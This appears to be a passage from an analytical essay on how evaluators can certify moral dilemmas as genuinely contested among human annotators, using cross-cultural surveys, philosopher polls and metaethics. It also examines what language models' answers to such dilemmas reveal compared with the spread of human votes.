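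Different rates of confusion can look like a difference in values. Suppose 80 percent of people in both regions would choose A if they understood the dilemma, and those who are confused guess. A would get 74 percent in the East and 77 percent in the West. If the confused participants instead misread the text and gave the opposite of their intended answer, the figures would be 68 and 74 percent, and the dilemma would look contested in only one region. These rates of confusion are far too low to explain a gap like the 24 points between China and Germany on Switch, but they could explain many smaller ones.

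National samples can also differ in ways unrelated to nationality. Bago and colleagues' American participants averaged 21 years old, and their Japanese participants averaged 44. About 30 percent of their whole sample was male, compared with 75 percent of Awad and colleagues' survey takers. Before attributing a gap to culture, an evaluator should at least compare people of similar age, gender and education.

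### Small-scale societies

Most cross-national research samples people in industrialised states, often students or internet users. Winking and Koster instead worked in a village of about 350 Mayangna and Miskito people in Nicaragua, most of whom live by farming. Their first study included 95 people, roughly three-quarters of the village's adults. Some judged the usual trolley problems, while others judged versions with a cattle stampede, in which a man could close a gate to redirect the herd or push somebody off a fence into its path.

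The villagers accepted sacrifice more readily than previously sampled populations did. They also showed no omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. Many dilemmas about killing and letting die rely on that distinction, so people without the bias may see less conflict in them.

Only 32 villagers answered each trolley problem in the first study, so a vote would have to be 17 to 15 or closer to pass the 70 percent rule. Small samples are a general difficulty in certifying dilemmas for small societies, which may not have enough adults to form separate groups for many versions.

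The Yali, an indigenous people in Papua, Indonesia, rarely chose to sacrifice one person for five. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, also reports that people from the Yali's home region were less inclined to sacrifice than Canadians. According to Winking and Koster, the researchers who surveyed the Yali explained that participants feared the victim's relatives would avenge him. If so, many refused because they expected more deaths, a consequence the dilemma's author did not have in mind. An evaluator who pools their votes with those of people who object to killing on principle will count two different reasons as one side of a dispute.

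Societies also differ in how much intentions matter to moral judgment. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* describes the largest systematic experiment on this, in which Barrett and colleagues (2016) asked people in ten societies to judge wrongs such as theft, battery and poisoning a well. Most people judge accidental harm less harshly than intentional harm, but Awad and colleagues note that this distinction disappears in some small-scale societies. In a related experiment, McNamara and colleagues found that indigenous Fijians on Yasawa Island judged accidents more harshly than Indo-Fijians or North Americans did. Prompting participants to think about the character's thoughts changed the Yasawans' judgments more than the other groups', so Yasawans may not normally pay much attention to those thoughts.

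In an invented dilemma, annotators must decide whether to banish a man who poisoned a well by accident. City dwellers might nearly all forgive him, while people in a society that judges by outcomes might nearly all banish him. The dilemma would not appear contested if all the annotators came from one of these groups, but it could if they came from both.

### How much demographics explain

Age, gender, education, religion and politics might also divide annotators within one country. Most measurements of these divisions come from research on offensive or unsafe text, and the results could differ for dilemmas.

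Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built the *DICES Dataset* to study how safety ratings of chatbot conversations vary with the rater's background. It includes the 350 conversations that Pandita and colleagues later reused. Every rater judged all 350, so differences between groups can't come from differences in the material. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) used a much broader pool of more than 4,000 annotators from 21 countries, balanced by age and gender. They judged about 4,500 sentences for offensiveness. Their judgments varied substantially between regions, and their moral values helped explain the variation.

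However, background usually explains only a small share of the variance in people's answers. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, found that demographic, social and behavioural variables accounted for less than 10 percent of the variance in existing datasets of subjective judgments. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained language models to predict individual annotators' answers on five tasks. Adding demographic profiles improved the predictions, but mainly because the models learned the habits of particular annotators rather than what people with the same background had in common.

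These results are a strong argument against using a few demographic labels to predict how a person will vote, but they don't justify leaving group splits out of a certificate. Even if group membership explains only 10 percent of the variance in votes, two equal groups in an evenly divided pool differ by about 32 percentage points.

An average over many items can also hide the few on which groups differ greatly. Suppose two equal groups judge 20 evenly split dilemmas. They differ by 80 percentage points on one dilemma and not at all on the other 19. Group membership explains 64 percent of the variance on the first dilemma but only about 3 percent on average across all 20. Religion probably matters more for a dilemma about mercy killing than for one about a shared kitchen, so an evaluator should check each dilemma separately.

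Moral attitudes predict ratings better than demographics do. Bago and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire about harming some people for the benefit of others. One statement was that it is right to harm an innocent person if this is necessary to help several others. Agreement with such statements correlated at 0.40 to 0.45 with ratings of the sacrifice in their dilemmas, or 16 to 20 percent of the variance. A second set of questions, about caring for all people equally, correlated at only 0.05 to 0.20, or at most 4 percent. The statements in the first questionnaire closely resemble the dilemmas themselves, which makes its higher correlation less impressive.

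Evaluators should recruit a mixed pool of annotators. With anonymous annotator identifiers, they can then look for people who vote alike across many dilemmas, even if those people share no demographic label.

### Translation

A certificate also depends on the language of the text. Awad and colleagues offered their problems in ten languages and checked the translations by back-translation. One translator puts the text into the new language, another translates it back without seeing the original, and the researchers compare the result with the original. This catches factual errors, such as a wrong number of people on the track, but is less likely to reveal that a word for "should" is more forceful in one language than in another.

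An evaluator could test for this by randomly assigning bilingual people to one version or the other. If their votes differ, the wording is at least partly responsible, because both groups come from the same pool. But the participants need to be equally comfortable in both languages. *Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa et al., 2014) found that people were more willing to push the man off the footbridge when they read the problem in a foreign language. That effect is also a reason to report the share of non-native speakers, whom Bago and colleagues excluded.

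A faithful translation can still describe something unfamiliar, such as a trolley to people in a farming village. Winking and Koster replaced the trolley with a cattle stampede but kept the numbers and the basic choice. That probably made the problem easier to picture. But the adapted version is a different text, and people may have views about cattle and fences that they don't have about trolleys, so it needs its own certificate.

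### Whose split should count

Statistics can show how a pool of annotators divides, but they can't determine which pool matters. In practice, researchers often inherit that choice from older datasets. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 45 datasets and traces the vast majority to ETHICS, Scruples and Social-Chem-101, the last of which also relies mainly on Reddit and crowd workers. It also notes that Reddit over-represents young men in North America, so a new benchmark can inherit that slant even if its creators never used Reddit themselves.

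One view is that the general public should decide, because moral questions belong to everyone. A random sample gives each person the same chance of being selected and prevents companies from choosing their own judges. But someone still has to decide which public to ask and how to weight its members. Awad and colleagues' averages count every country equally, while weighting by population would give China and India far more influence. In the University of Exeter's *Perception of when its acceptable to sacrifice one person* (2020), Awad said it was hard to tell whether the differences between countries are big enough to require different rules for machines.

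A developer may care more about the people who use its model, which is reasonable for some purposes. If 90 percent of its users came from the first of the two towns, 82 percent of users would choose A, and the developer would have little reason to call the dilemma contested among them. But a model's advice can affect people who never use it. Users of a hiring tool, for example, are mostly employers, and their votes don't show what applicants would think.

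One option is to ask the people affected, as the proposal for stakeholder-aligned systems in kidney allocation does. Patients know things about waiting for a kidney that healthy people may overlook, but they also have a stake in the answer. If half the patients are young, half are old, and each group prefers to save people its own age, the vote will be even but will reflect competing interests more than competing values. Some of those affected, such as small children, can't vote at all.

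The remaining option is to ask experts. Clausen and colleagues criticise the field for relying on laypeople to apply complex theoretical concepts, and describe a hybrid approach in which moral principles constrain what researchers take from popular judgment. Doctors are also less likely than the public to misjudge a patient's prognosis. But knowing the facts doesn't make someone an authority on how to weigh them, and experts who trained together may share assumptions that outsiders would question. Professional philosophers have a better claim to expertise in how to weigh the facts, but how much their votes can settle is disputed.

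The evaluator should sample annotators from the population the claim is about, such as the broad public for a claim that "people disagree" or nurses for a claim that nurses disagree. If a model serves several very different populations, the evaluator could require a dilemma to pass separately in each one. This would guarantee real disagreement within every population, but it would also exclude dilemmas like that of the two towns, where any answer sides with one group against another. Those dilemmas are worth keeping on a separate list, labelled with the group that favours each option.

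### Why a certificate needs a date

Opinions change, so even a certificate for the right pool will eventually go out of date. Awad and colleagues cite Hannikainen, Machery and Cushman (2018), who found that acceptance of sacrifice in footbridge-type dilemmas has risen steadily over recent decades, reaching about 45 to 60 percent among people born after 1990. Awad and colleagues' country average of 51 percent for Footbridge falls within that range, but they caution that other features of their young, educated sample could also explain it.

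If the difference is mainly between generations, the split will move even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 2 percent of a country's adults are replaced each year, and the newcomers are 30 points more likely to choose A than the people they replace. Support for A will then rise by 0.6 points a year, so a dilemma that starts at 66 percent will pass the 70 percent limit in about seven years. A new law, a widely reported scandal or a change in who uses a survey platform could move the split much faster.

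Language models may cause some of the change. Krügel and colleagues (2023), cited by Clausen and colleagues, found that advice from a model can influence users' decisions. If many people start asking models about their dilemmas, and the models mostly give the same answer, a question that divided people in 2020 might divide them less in 2030. The votes would still be real, but they would no longer be evidence of what people think without the models' influence.

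Small shifts are hard to detect on a single dilemma, so it is better to retest a random sample of the whole set with the same wording, recruitment and screening. A certificate should include the dates on which its annotators voted, since publication may come years later. Awad and colleagues' problems, for example, ran on the website from June 2017 to March 2019.

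## Whether an even split shows that no answer is dominant

Suppose the tuition question has passed every check: the votes are close to even, and the evaluator has found no sign of guessing, misreading or machine-written answers. It is tempting to conclude that neither answer is dominant. The argument goes like this:

1. If one answer were dominant, most informed and careful people would choose it.
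2. These annotators are informed and careful, and they divide almost evenly.
3. So probably neither answer is dominant.

If "dominant" is used loosely to mean the answer nearly all informed people would choose, the first premise is true by definition, and the only doubt is whether the annotators are informed. If it is used strictly to mean an option that is best without weighing any considerations against each other, the premise could be false, but people who understand the facts should seldom miss such an option.

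The argument is much weaker if the evaluator wants to conclude that neither answer is right. An answer can be right without being dominant because its advantages outweigh real drawbacks, and careful people can weigh these incorrectly. The more often they do, the weaker the evidence from a split. In a hypothetical collection, half the dilemmas have a right answer and half don't, and 60 percent of those without one pass the 70 percent rule. If 5 percent of those with a right answer also pass, about 8 percent of the certified dilemmas have a right answer. If 30 percent pass, a third of the certified dilemmas have one.

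### When careful people miss the answer

The philosopher David Wiggins stated the first premise in general form: "If X is true, then X will under favourable circumstances command convergence" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement*, 2021). Passing a comprehension check falls far short of favourable circumstances. Slavery was once intensely debated, so a vote at the time might well have split, but hardly anyone now thinks the question was open.

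An even split can occur when one answer is dominant, if half the annotators share a bias against that answer. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) criticises the Moral Machine with the example of a culture that assigns less value to members of a minority. Annotators from that culture might be asked which of two patients should get a doctor's only dose of medicine, when the minority patient arrived first and is sicker. If half of them choose the other patient because of this bias, the dilemma will be certified as having no dominant answer. Neither a comprehension check nor a retest would catch the problem, because the annotators have read the dilemma correctly and hold firm views.

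Self-interest can divide people in the same way, because they may resist a moral view that condemns something they want to do. Suppose the question is whether a landlord must warn a new tenant about noisy neighbours, and half the annotators are landlords. The evaluator can ask annotators whether they have been landlords or tenants and compare the two groups' votes. This comparison isn't possible when all the annotators have the same stake, such as when a pool of well-off people judges what the well-off owe to the poor.

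### The surprisingly popular answer

Careful people can also miss the right answer because few of them know the fact that settles the question. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because they knew it as a large, historic city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg.

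Prelec and colleagues imagine that 60 percent of people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and that 90 percent would say yes if it really were. A poll of 100 people would then split about 60 to 40. That is close enough to pass the 70 percent rule, although the question has one right answer and the minority knows it. Confidence ratings wouldn't help, because in the actual study both sides were about equally sure.

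The method asks each person for their own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. It then selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. In the study, those who said yes expected almost everyone to agree with them, while those who said no expected to be outnumbered. In the imagined example, people know that either 60 or 90 percent will say yes, but not which, so their predictions fall between the two. The actual 60 percent is lower than the average prediction, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer.

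Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority vote overall, 48 percent fewer on the capitals, but only 14 percent fewer on general knowledge. People mostly predicted splits between 40 and 60 percent on the general knowledge questions, which left the method few chances to overturn a majority. Annotators may well predict close votes on moral dilemmas too.

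Prelec and colleagues suggest using the method on questions whose answers nobody can verify, such as artistic merit and legal disputes, but they tested it only on questions with known answers. A deeper problem with applying it to moral questions is that it assumes an answer gets more votes if it is true than it would if it were false. That is reasonable for capitals, which people learn from maps and teachers. For the tuition question, it would mean that more people would judge not paying to be acceptable if it really were acceptable than if it weren't. John Mackie, a philosopher who denied that there are objective moral facts, thought that moral opinions mostly reflect how people live. If he was right, the votes would be the same whether not paying was acceptable or unacceptable.

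A moral view can also be surprisingly popular because people keep it to themselves. Awad and colleagues suggested that people may avoid endorsing sacrifice in places where friends are hard to replace. Annotators in those places might underestimate how many others would push the man off the footbridge. The method would then select pushing without any evidence that pushing is right.

When the vote is close, small errors in the predictions can decide the result. Suppose 55 of 100 annotators find it acceptable not to pay and predict that 70 percent will agree, while the other 45 predict that 40 percent will find it acceptable. The average prediction is 56.5 percent, which is above the actual 55 percent, so "unacceptable" is surprisingly popular. If the 45 had predicted 35 percent, the average would be 54.25 percent and the method would select "acceptable".

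The predictions are still worth collecting as a clue. According to PsyPost, Seung said that the method requires only that specialised information exists, not any expectation about who has it. If one side of a split expects to be outnumbered and the other expects near-universal agreement, the evaluator should ask the first side for its reasons, because it may know something about student loans that the other side doesn't.

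### Whether information and discussion shrink the split

The second premise is that informed annotators still divide, but annotators who have understood the text may still lack facts or expect different consequences. If better information or an hour's discussion would bring most annotators to one answer, the original split is weak evidence of what informed people think.

*Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) reports two studies of group discussion, one at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires (3,288 people analyzed) and one at a TED conference in Vancouver (582). Participants rated how acceptable an action was from 0 to 10, then discussed it in groups of three for up to two minutes and tried to agree on a number. In Buenos Aires, they also gave a second private rating. The scenarios included a late abortion and the case of the crying baby and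 the soldiers.

After the discussion, the average of the members' private ratings became more extreme in 41.1 percent of debates and less extreme in 42.5 percent, with no change in the rest. Shifts toward the middle averaged 1.49 points, and shifts away from it averaged 1.11. Across all debates, the net shift was only about 0.2 points toward the middle.

Those shares don't show whether the members moved closer together. If three people start at 0, 5 and 10 and all end at 5, their average hasn't moved. Navajas and colleagues also tested whether the two most opposed members influenced each other. In groups that reached consensus, each extra point in one member's first rating was associated with a final rating about a third of a point higher from the other. They found no such influence in groups that failed to agree, or in a control experiment where students rated the scenarios twice without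 talking. Discussion therefore seems to have changed some minds. Agreement was more likely when the member with the middle rating was confident, and that member had the most influence on the group's rating. The change may have come through compromise, so a group settling on 5 doesn't show that 5 is right.

Two minutes is short, but longer discussion doesn't always reduce disagreement. In 2018, a citizens' jury of 15 New Zealanders heard arguments about assisted dying, deliberated together and ended up more polarised.

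Changes of opinion may not last, either. In *Deliberation and Polarization*, people divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. Groups chose more moderate divisions, but the effect vanished once people decided alone again. *Compromising on Moral Issues*, which used ten moral dilemmas, found that each group's judgments moved toward its majority view and that later individual judgments did change. The two experiments differ in so many other ways that it is hard to say why their results differ.

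A dilemma can look settled because people moved toward the majority, without any new argument. Suppose 65 percent of a pool favour A, the evaluator divides people into random groups of three, and everyone adopts their group's majority view. Support for A rises to about 72 percent, and the dilemma fails the 70 percent rule. An evenly divided pool would stay evenly divided, although every group in it had become unanimous.

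More information can also increase disagreement. Stein, Romeijn and Mäs (2025), in *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?*, ran computer simulations of groups whose members have conflicting stakes. With limited information, these groups could reach a consensus where full information would have left them fundamentally divided. The simulations show that this is possible, but not how often it happens among real people.

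An evaluator who wants to claim that informed people are divided should give a random half of the annotators a page of relevant facts and arguments from both sides, then have everyone vote privately. If both halves split about the same way, the claim is better supported.

### How philosophers vote

Professional philosophers have had years to learn about and discuss these questions, so a split among them is harder to attribute to ignorance. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a survey from late 2020, which 1,785 of the 7,685 invited philosophers (23 percent) completed. The table gives the percentage who accepted or leaned toward each answer. Some chose more than one answer, so a row can add up to more than 100.

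| Question | More popular view | Less popular view | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, one person on a side track | Switch, 63.4 | Don't switch, 13.3 | 23.4 |
| Footbridge | Don't push, 56.0 | Push, 22.0 | 22.0 |
| Eating animals | Permissible, 48.0 | Vegetarian or vegan, 44.9 | 9.9 |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible, 75.1 | Permissible, 17.7 | 7.1 |
| First-trimester abortion | Permissible, 81.7 | Impermissible, 13.1 | 5.4 |

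The trolley cases pass the 70 percent rule only if the "other" answers count, including views that respondents wrote in themselves. No answer then exceeds 70 percent in either case. Among respondents who took one of the two sides, about 83 percent would switch and 72 percent would not push, so both cases fail. The footbridge case was closer to even in the 42-country survey, but that survey asked about approval. Bourget and Chalmers asked what one ought to do, and a person can approve of an act without thinking it obligatory.

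Philosophers agree on some questions that divide the public. According to Pew Research Center's *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (2026), Republicans and Democrats differ sharply on whether abortion and the death penalty are morally wrong. Philosophers mostly agree on both. But they are almost evenly divided on eating meat, which Pew Research Center found that 96 percent of American adults consider acceptable or not a moral issue.

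The votes can't show whether the philosophers have noticed something that the public has missed or the profession attracts people who already think alike. *Bioethicists Today*, a survey of a neighbouring profession, found that bioethicists' views on particular issues follow from their broader moral commitments, and that the field is far less diverse than the American population. Bourget and Chalmers don't present their survey results as a guide to what is true, because they think it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

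Expert opinion also shifts over time. The gap between switching and not switching narrowed by about six points in departments comparable to those in a 2009 survey. Daily Nous' *What Philosophers Believe* lists a move toward not switching among the largest changes in people who answered both surveys. Bourget and Chalmers take the generally small changes in that group as a sign that philosophers rarely change their views. But these are net figures, so people who move in opposite directions cancel out.

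When Bourget and Chalmers asked whether two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, 70.2 percent said yes and 19.4 percent said no. If the majority is right, even perfectly informed and careful annotators might disagree about a dilemma that has a right answer.

### What philosophers infer from lasting disagreement

Moral realists hold that moral truths do not depend on what anyone thinks. If Jane and Eric disagree about whether the Earth is more than four thousand years old, their disagreement does not change its age, and realists see moral disputes the same way. They attribute much moral disagreement to factual error, self-interest, prejudice or too little reflection. Derek Parfit added that people have pursued secular moral reasoning for only a short time, so it is too early to give up on agreement. A realist can therefore accept that a dilemma is contested and still think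 that half the annotators are wrong. In the survey by Bourget and Chalmers, 62.1 percent of philosophers favoured realism and 26.1 percent rejected it.

Mackie argued that differences between moral codes are more easily explained by different ways of life than by distorted perceptions of objective values. In his example, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. He admitted that disagreement alone doesn't show that there are no moral facts. His explanation is also compatible with such facts existing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so at most it removes one reason for believing in them.

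Singh objects that if disagreement among experts were enough to infer anti-realism, the same reasoning would count against anti-realism, because experts also disagree about whether moral realism is true. This is a good reply to anyone who treats disagreement as sufficient proof, but it doesn't make realism more likely.

Relativists such as Gilbert Harman and David Wong hold that moral truth depends on the standards of a person or group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2015) notes that many philosophers are quite critical of this view. On a relativist reading, people who put their own children first and people who put the wider family first may both be right by their own standards, so the split would show that the question has two answers rather than none.

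Some realists, among them David Brink and Russ Shafer-Landau, accept that certain moral questions have no determinate answer. "Enough help for a brother" may be too vague to settle the tuition question, or the values on each side may have no common measure. Don Loeb and others have replied that competent people would probably notice this and avoid confident views. If so, a split between two confident groups is poor evidence that a question has no answer, and a pool of annotators who each feel torn would fit that conclusion much better.

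When two options have no common measure, a small improvement to one may not settle the choice, as it would if they were equally good. Some philosophers also think that in some dilemmas every available act is wrong, such as when someone has made two solemn promises and can keep only one. Annotators who think both acts are wrong can't say so in a forced choice, but they can if the evaluator asks about each option separately.

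### Answers missing from the vote

Even if annotators are right that neither listed option beats the other, an unlisted option may beat both. The narrator could lend his brother the money, or pay for one year and see how it goes. Suppose 90 of 100 annotators would choose the loan if the survey offered it. They might still split 50 to 50 when the only options are to pay everything or nothing, even though the narrator's actual problem has an answer that nearly everyone accepts.

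To find such options, the evaluator can first ask a small group what they would do, without giving them a list. If one person in ten would think of a loan, 30 open answers have about a 96 percent chance of including it. The evaluator can then add the loan as an option or rule it out in the text, for instance by saying that the brother could never repay it. After either change, the evaluator needs to collect new votes.

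A near-unanimous vote doesn't prove strict dominance either, as the pedestrian case shows. People in a broad pool might also stop agreeing if they studied the question more closely. 96 percent of Americans see nothing wrong with eating meat, but philosophers, many of whom have presumably read the arguments, are divided. An evaluator who needs clear-cut dilemmas for comparison should choose ones where someone can also explain why the losing option is worse.

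### The claim that survives

An even split does support the claim that this pool of annotators has no consensus answer, given these options and this wording. That claim doesn't depend on whether realists or relativists are right, or on what the annotators would think after another year of discussion.

An even split is enough for an evaluator who wants to know whether a model takes sides on questions that divide its users. A model that always condemns the narrator has taken one side of a real dispute, whichever side is correct. An even split also lets the evaluator compare the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's. Dickerson and colleagues stress that models can look aligned with people on unambiguous cases and diverge sharply on contested ones, and the votes alone are enough to find the contested cases. An even split is also a good reason to leave a dilemma out of an answer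 key, unless the evaluator has an argument for one answer that doesn't rest on its popularity.

The claim doesn't show that both answers are equally good, that a model ought to treat the question as open, or that a model's choice reflects its values. For example, a model that denies that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania may side with a minority of people, but its answer reflects knowledge that the capital is Harrisburg. Before treating a choice as a sign of values, the evaluator also needs evidence from annotators' reasons and factual beliefs that the two sides don't disagree simply because they know different things.

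## What a model's choices on contested dilemmas show

Suppose a model condemns the narrator of the tuition question in 95 of 100 runs. Because the invented annotators split 55 to 45, the evaluator has no grounds for marking that verdict wrong. The evaluator can more reasonably read it as a sign that the model prioritizes helping a brother over the claims of the narrator's own children. If nearly all annotators had sided with the narrator, the model would probably have misread the story or missed an obvious answer.

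One dilemma can't confirm that reading, because the model may have reacted to another detail, such as the narrator's income. The evaluator needs several contested dilemmas in which the same values conflict and the other details differ. If the model sides with the wider family in 18 of 20, no detail of a single story explains the pattern. The choices also have to stay the same when the evaluator repeats a question, rewords it or swaps the options.

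### Matching people or holding a firm view

Evaluators judge such choices by two standards. Under the first, a model's answers should split as people's do, so it should condemn the narrator in about 45 of 100 runs. Under the second, the model should prefer the same answer consistently and give good reasons for it.

The argument for matching a model's answers to the spread of human answers is that many people consult the same system. If thousands of users ask about family money and the model always condemns the person who keeps it, they all hear a judgment that only about half of people share. Dickerson and colleagues argue that such a model hides reasonable disagreement and makes its recommendations harder to contest. They answer the objection that one model isn't a population by pointing out that a deployed system answers the same kind of question many times, so its overall pattern of answers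 matters.

On the other hand, a model that gives each answer as often as human annotators do can give two people with the same problem opposite verdicts by chance, and neither sees how divided the answers are. Two patients who need the same kidney could accept an open coin toss as fair, but they would have a legitimate complaint about a system that picked one of them at random and then gave reasons for its choice. A model with a firm preference is at least predictable, so critics can find the preference and argue against it. The split among annotators may also reflect prejudice and misreading, which a model should not copy.

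The second standard also requires reasons, which are harder to check than verdicts. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* compares the moral principles that annotators and models cited for 500 items adapted from ETHICS. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the annotators' majority verdict 88 to 89 percent of the time. But on questions of everyday right and wrong, the principles cited by annotators and models overlapped by only 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.42 among annotators and 0.69 among those three models.

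The reason a model gives may also have had no effect on its verdict. An evaluator can test this by changing the facts. If the stated reason for condemning the narrator is that he can afford the fees, the verdict should soften in a version where he can't.

The right standard depends on the model's job. A model that stands in for survey respondents should match them, while one that allocates something should be consistent. A model that gives advice can instead set out both sides. Russo and colleagues tested replies that merged several viewpoints into one. Readers rated these as reflecting more perspectives (4.46 against 4.11 out of 7), but preferred them only 51.6 percent of the time. The researchers report that preference as statistically significant, which is puzzling because, with 500 comparisons, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time.

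### The gap between models and people

Russo and colleagues applied the matching standard to the Moral Dilemma Dataset. They asked a model about each dilemma once for every human judgment it had received, then compared the shares of "acceptable" judgments from people and from the model. The average gap was 0.25 for OpenAI's GPT models and 0.22 for a "council" that drew its answers from all ten models. When people were almost evenly split, the gaps rose to about 0.34 and 0.3.

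The ten models included GPT-4o-mini, o1, o3-mini, Llama 3 and three models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families. They date from 2024 and early 2025, so current systems may behave differently.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* concludes that alignment "deteriorates sharply when human disagreement increases". But the gap between model and human answers can grow even when the model's behaviour stays the same. If a model always gives the majority's answer, its gap is one minus the consensus score, which is 0.05 when 95 percent of people agree and 0.45 when 55 percent do.

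The table shows the expected gaps for three hypothetical models at the midpoint of each consensus band. The last column assumes 32 human votes and 32 model answers per dilemma.

| Consensus score | Always gives the majority answer | Always divides its answers evenly | Has the same leanings as the pool, so differs only by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
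| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Because the dataset has almost equal numbers of dilemmas in each band, a model that always sides with the majority and one that never takes a side both average 0.25, as the GPT models did. The average is therefore nearly useless for describing what a model does.

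In the results by band, the GPT models' gap was largest near an even split, which rules out a model that always divides its answers evenly. The gap there was 0.34, compared with 0.45 for a model that always follows the majority and 0.10 from chance alone. So these models answered contested dilemmas more uniformly than people did, but not completely uniformly. They could have given a single verdict on about two-thirds of the dilemmas and matched people on the rest, or leaned too far one way on nearly all of them. Researchers would have to publish each model's split on each dilemma beside the human split to show which happened.

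The gap also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary between runs. The figures above come from a temperature of 1. At 0, where a model nearly always repeats its most likely answer, the gap rose from 0.25 to 0.34 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.29 to 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though the models' moral leanings hadn't changed.

Those higher figures cast some doubt on the idea that models simply follow the majority. A model that always gave the majority's answer would average 0.25. To average 0.41, a model with one fixed answer per dilemma would have to give the minority's answer on roughly a third of the dilemmas, assuming those dilemmas were spread evenly over the bands. If they were mostly close calls, the share would be higher.

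The council's smaller gap also needs careful interpretation, because a council can split even when each model in it gives the same verdict every time. If seven of the ten models always condemn the narrator and three never do, the council divides 70 to 30.

#### A narrower set of values

Russo and colleagues also extracted the values that people and models mentioned when explaining their verdicts, and sorted them into 60 kinds. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2 percent of theirs. The two lists share nine values, so models mostly cite the same values as people, but far more repetitively. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's.

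Part of that difference probably comes from comparing a few models with thousands of commenters. One person explaining 1,618 verdicts would also repeat favourite words. It would be fairer to compare each model with individual commenters who had judged many dilemmas.

The researchers then tried to close the gap by giving the model a different set of values for each answer, drawn from the ones people tend to mention on the topic. This cut the average gap from 22 points to 8, about what chance would produce between two samples with the same leanings. On the most divided dilemmas it fell to 5 points, which seems too small. In 32 tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads differs from half by an average of 7 points, so independent answers shouldn't come that close to a near-even vote.

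Even if the result holds up, it doesn't show the model's priorities, because the model is applying values supplied by the instructions. That is a sensible way to imitate a crowd, but a model can pass the matching test with such instructions and still have a strong preference without them.

### Which consideration wins

An evaluator can infer a model's priorities from its choices across related cases. Dickerson and colleagues used eight profiles of kidney patients, which combined two ages, two drinking habits and two states of health, and compared every profile with every other. People generally put age first, but would pass over a young patient who drank heavily and had had cancer. Many models put drinking habits ahead of age. Two versions of DeepSeek always chose the younger patient, regardless of drinking habits or health. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

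That is much better evidence of a priority than any one choice, because the winner stayed the same while the other attributes varied. It also shows that people traded the considerations off against one another, while these models based every choice on just one, a difference that a vote count would miss.

Dickerson and colleagues tested models on pairs of transplant patients from Boerstler and colleagues' study. The models agreed with people on the clear-cut pairs, but on several controversial ones, most models favoured the patient whom most people had passed over. The models gave more weight to the years a patient would gain and the hours they would work after the transplant, while people cared more about waiting time and obesity.

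Dickerson and colleagues treat this as misalignment, but at least one of the pairs divided people 53 to 47, and siding with the minority on a pair that close is hardly a fault. The repeated preference for years gained is more interesting, because a hospital would want to know about it whether it agreed or objected.

The same study found that models gave much more uniform answers than people. Across 14 other pairs, people chose the less popular patient 17.3 percent of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 0.2 to 6.2 percent. This is mostly evidence about pairs with a clear human favorite, since the more popular patient got about 83 percent of people's choices on average. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a similar pattern on the Moral Machine's dilemmas, where larger models lean the same way as people overall but choose almost deterministically.

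Models also rarely chose to flip a coin, even when the researchers reworded that option. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still much less often than people did. A rule such as "always choose the younger patient" would explain this, since it settles every case unless the patients are the same age.

Training on 3,960 human decisions made four smaller models choose a coin flip more often, but they still missed more than 75 percent of the cases in which a person had chosen it. These misses may not reflect a lack of moral sensitivity, because people chose the coin flip at similar rates for every pair of patients. If people chose it a quarter of the time regardless of the patients, a model that chose it equally often at random would also miss 75 percent, and nobody could do much better without knowing who was answering.

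### Firm answers to dilemmas nobody voted on

Researchers still use the scenarios from the 2023 MoralChoice survey, though the survey itself is now mainly of historical interest. Scherrer and colleagues asked each of 28 models about every hard scenario in six forms, with ten answers per form. Most models were uncertain, but seven were fairly firm, with an average entropy of 0.7, or a split of about 80 to 20. Four of the seven (GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2) also agreed closely with one another, with a correlation of at least 0.75 between any two.

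Scherrer and colleagues suggested that training on human preferences had given these models preferences of their own, which carried over to ambiguous cases. That may be right, but their evidence depends on the scenarios being ambiguous, which no human vote had confirmed.

A model can have an average entropy of 0.7 without having a preference on any contested dilemma. It would get this average if it were certain about 30 percent of the scenarios and completely undecided about the rest. If that 30 percent had obvious answers, such as refusing to pay a friend for a final paper, its certainty would show only that it recognised them. Four capable models that recognised the same obvious answers would also tend to agree with one another.

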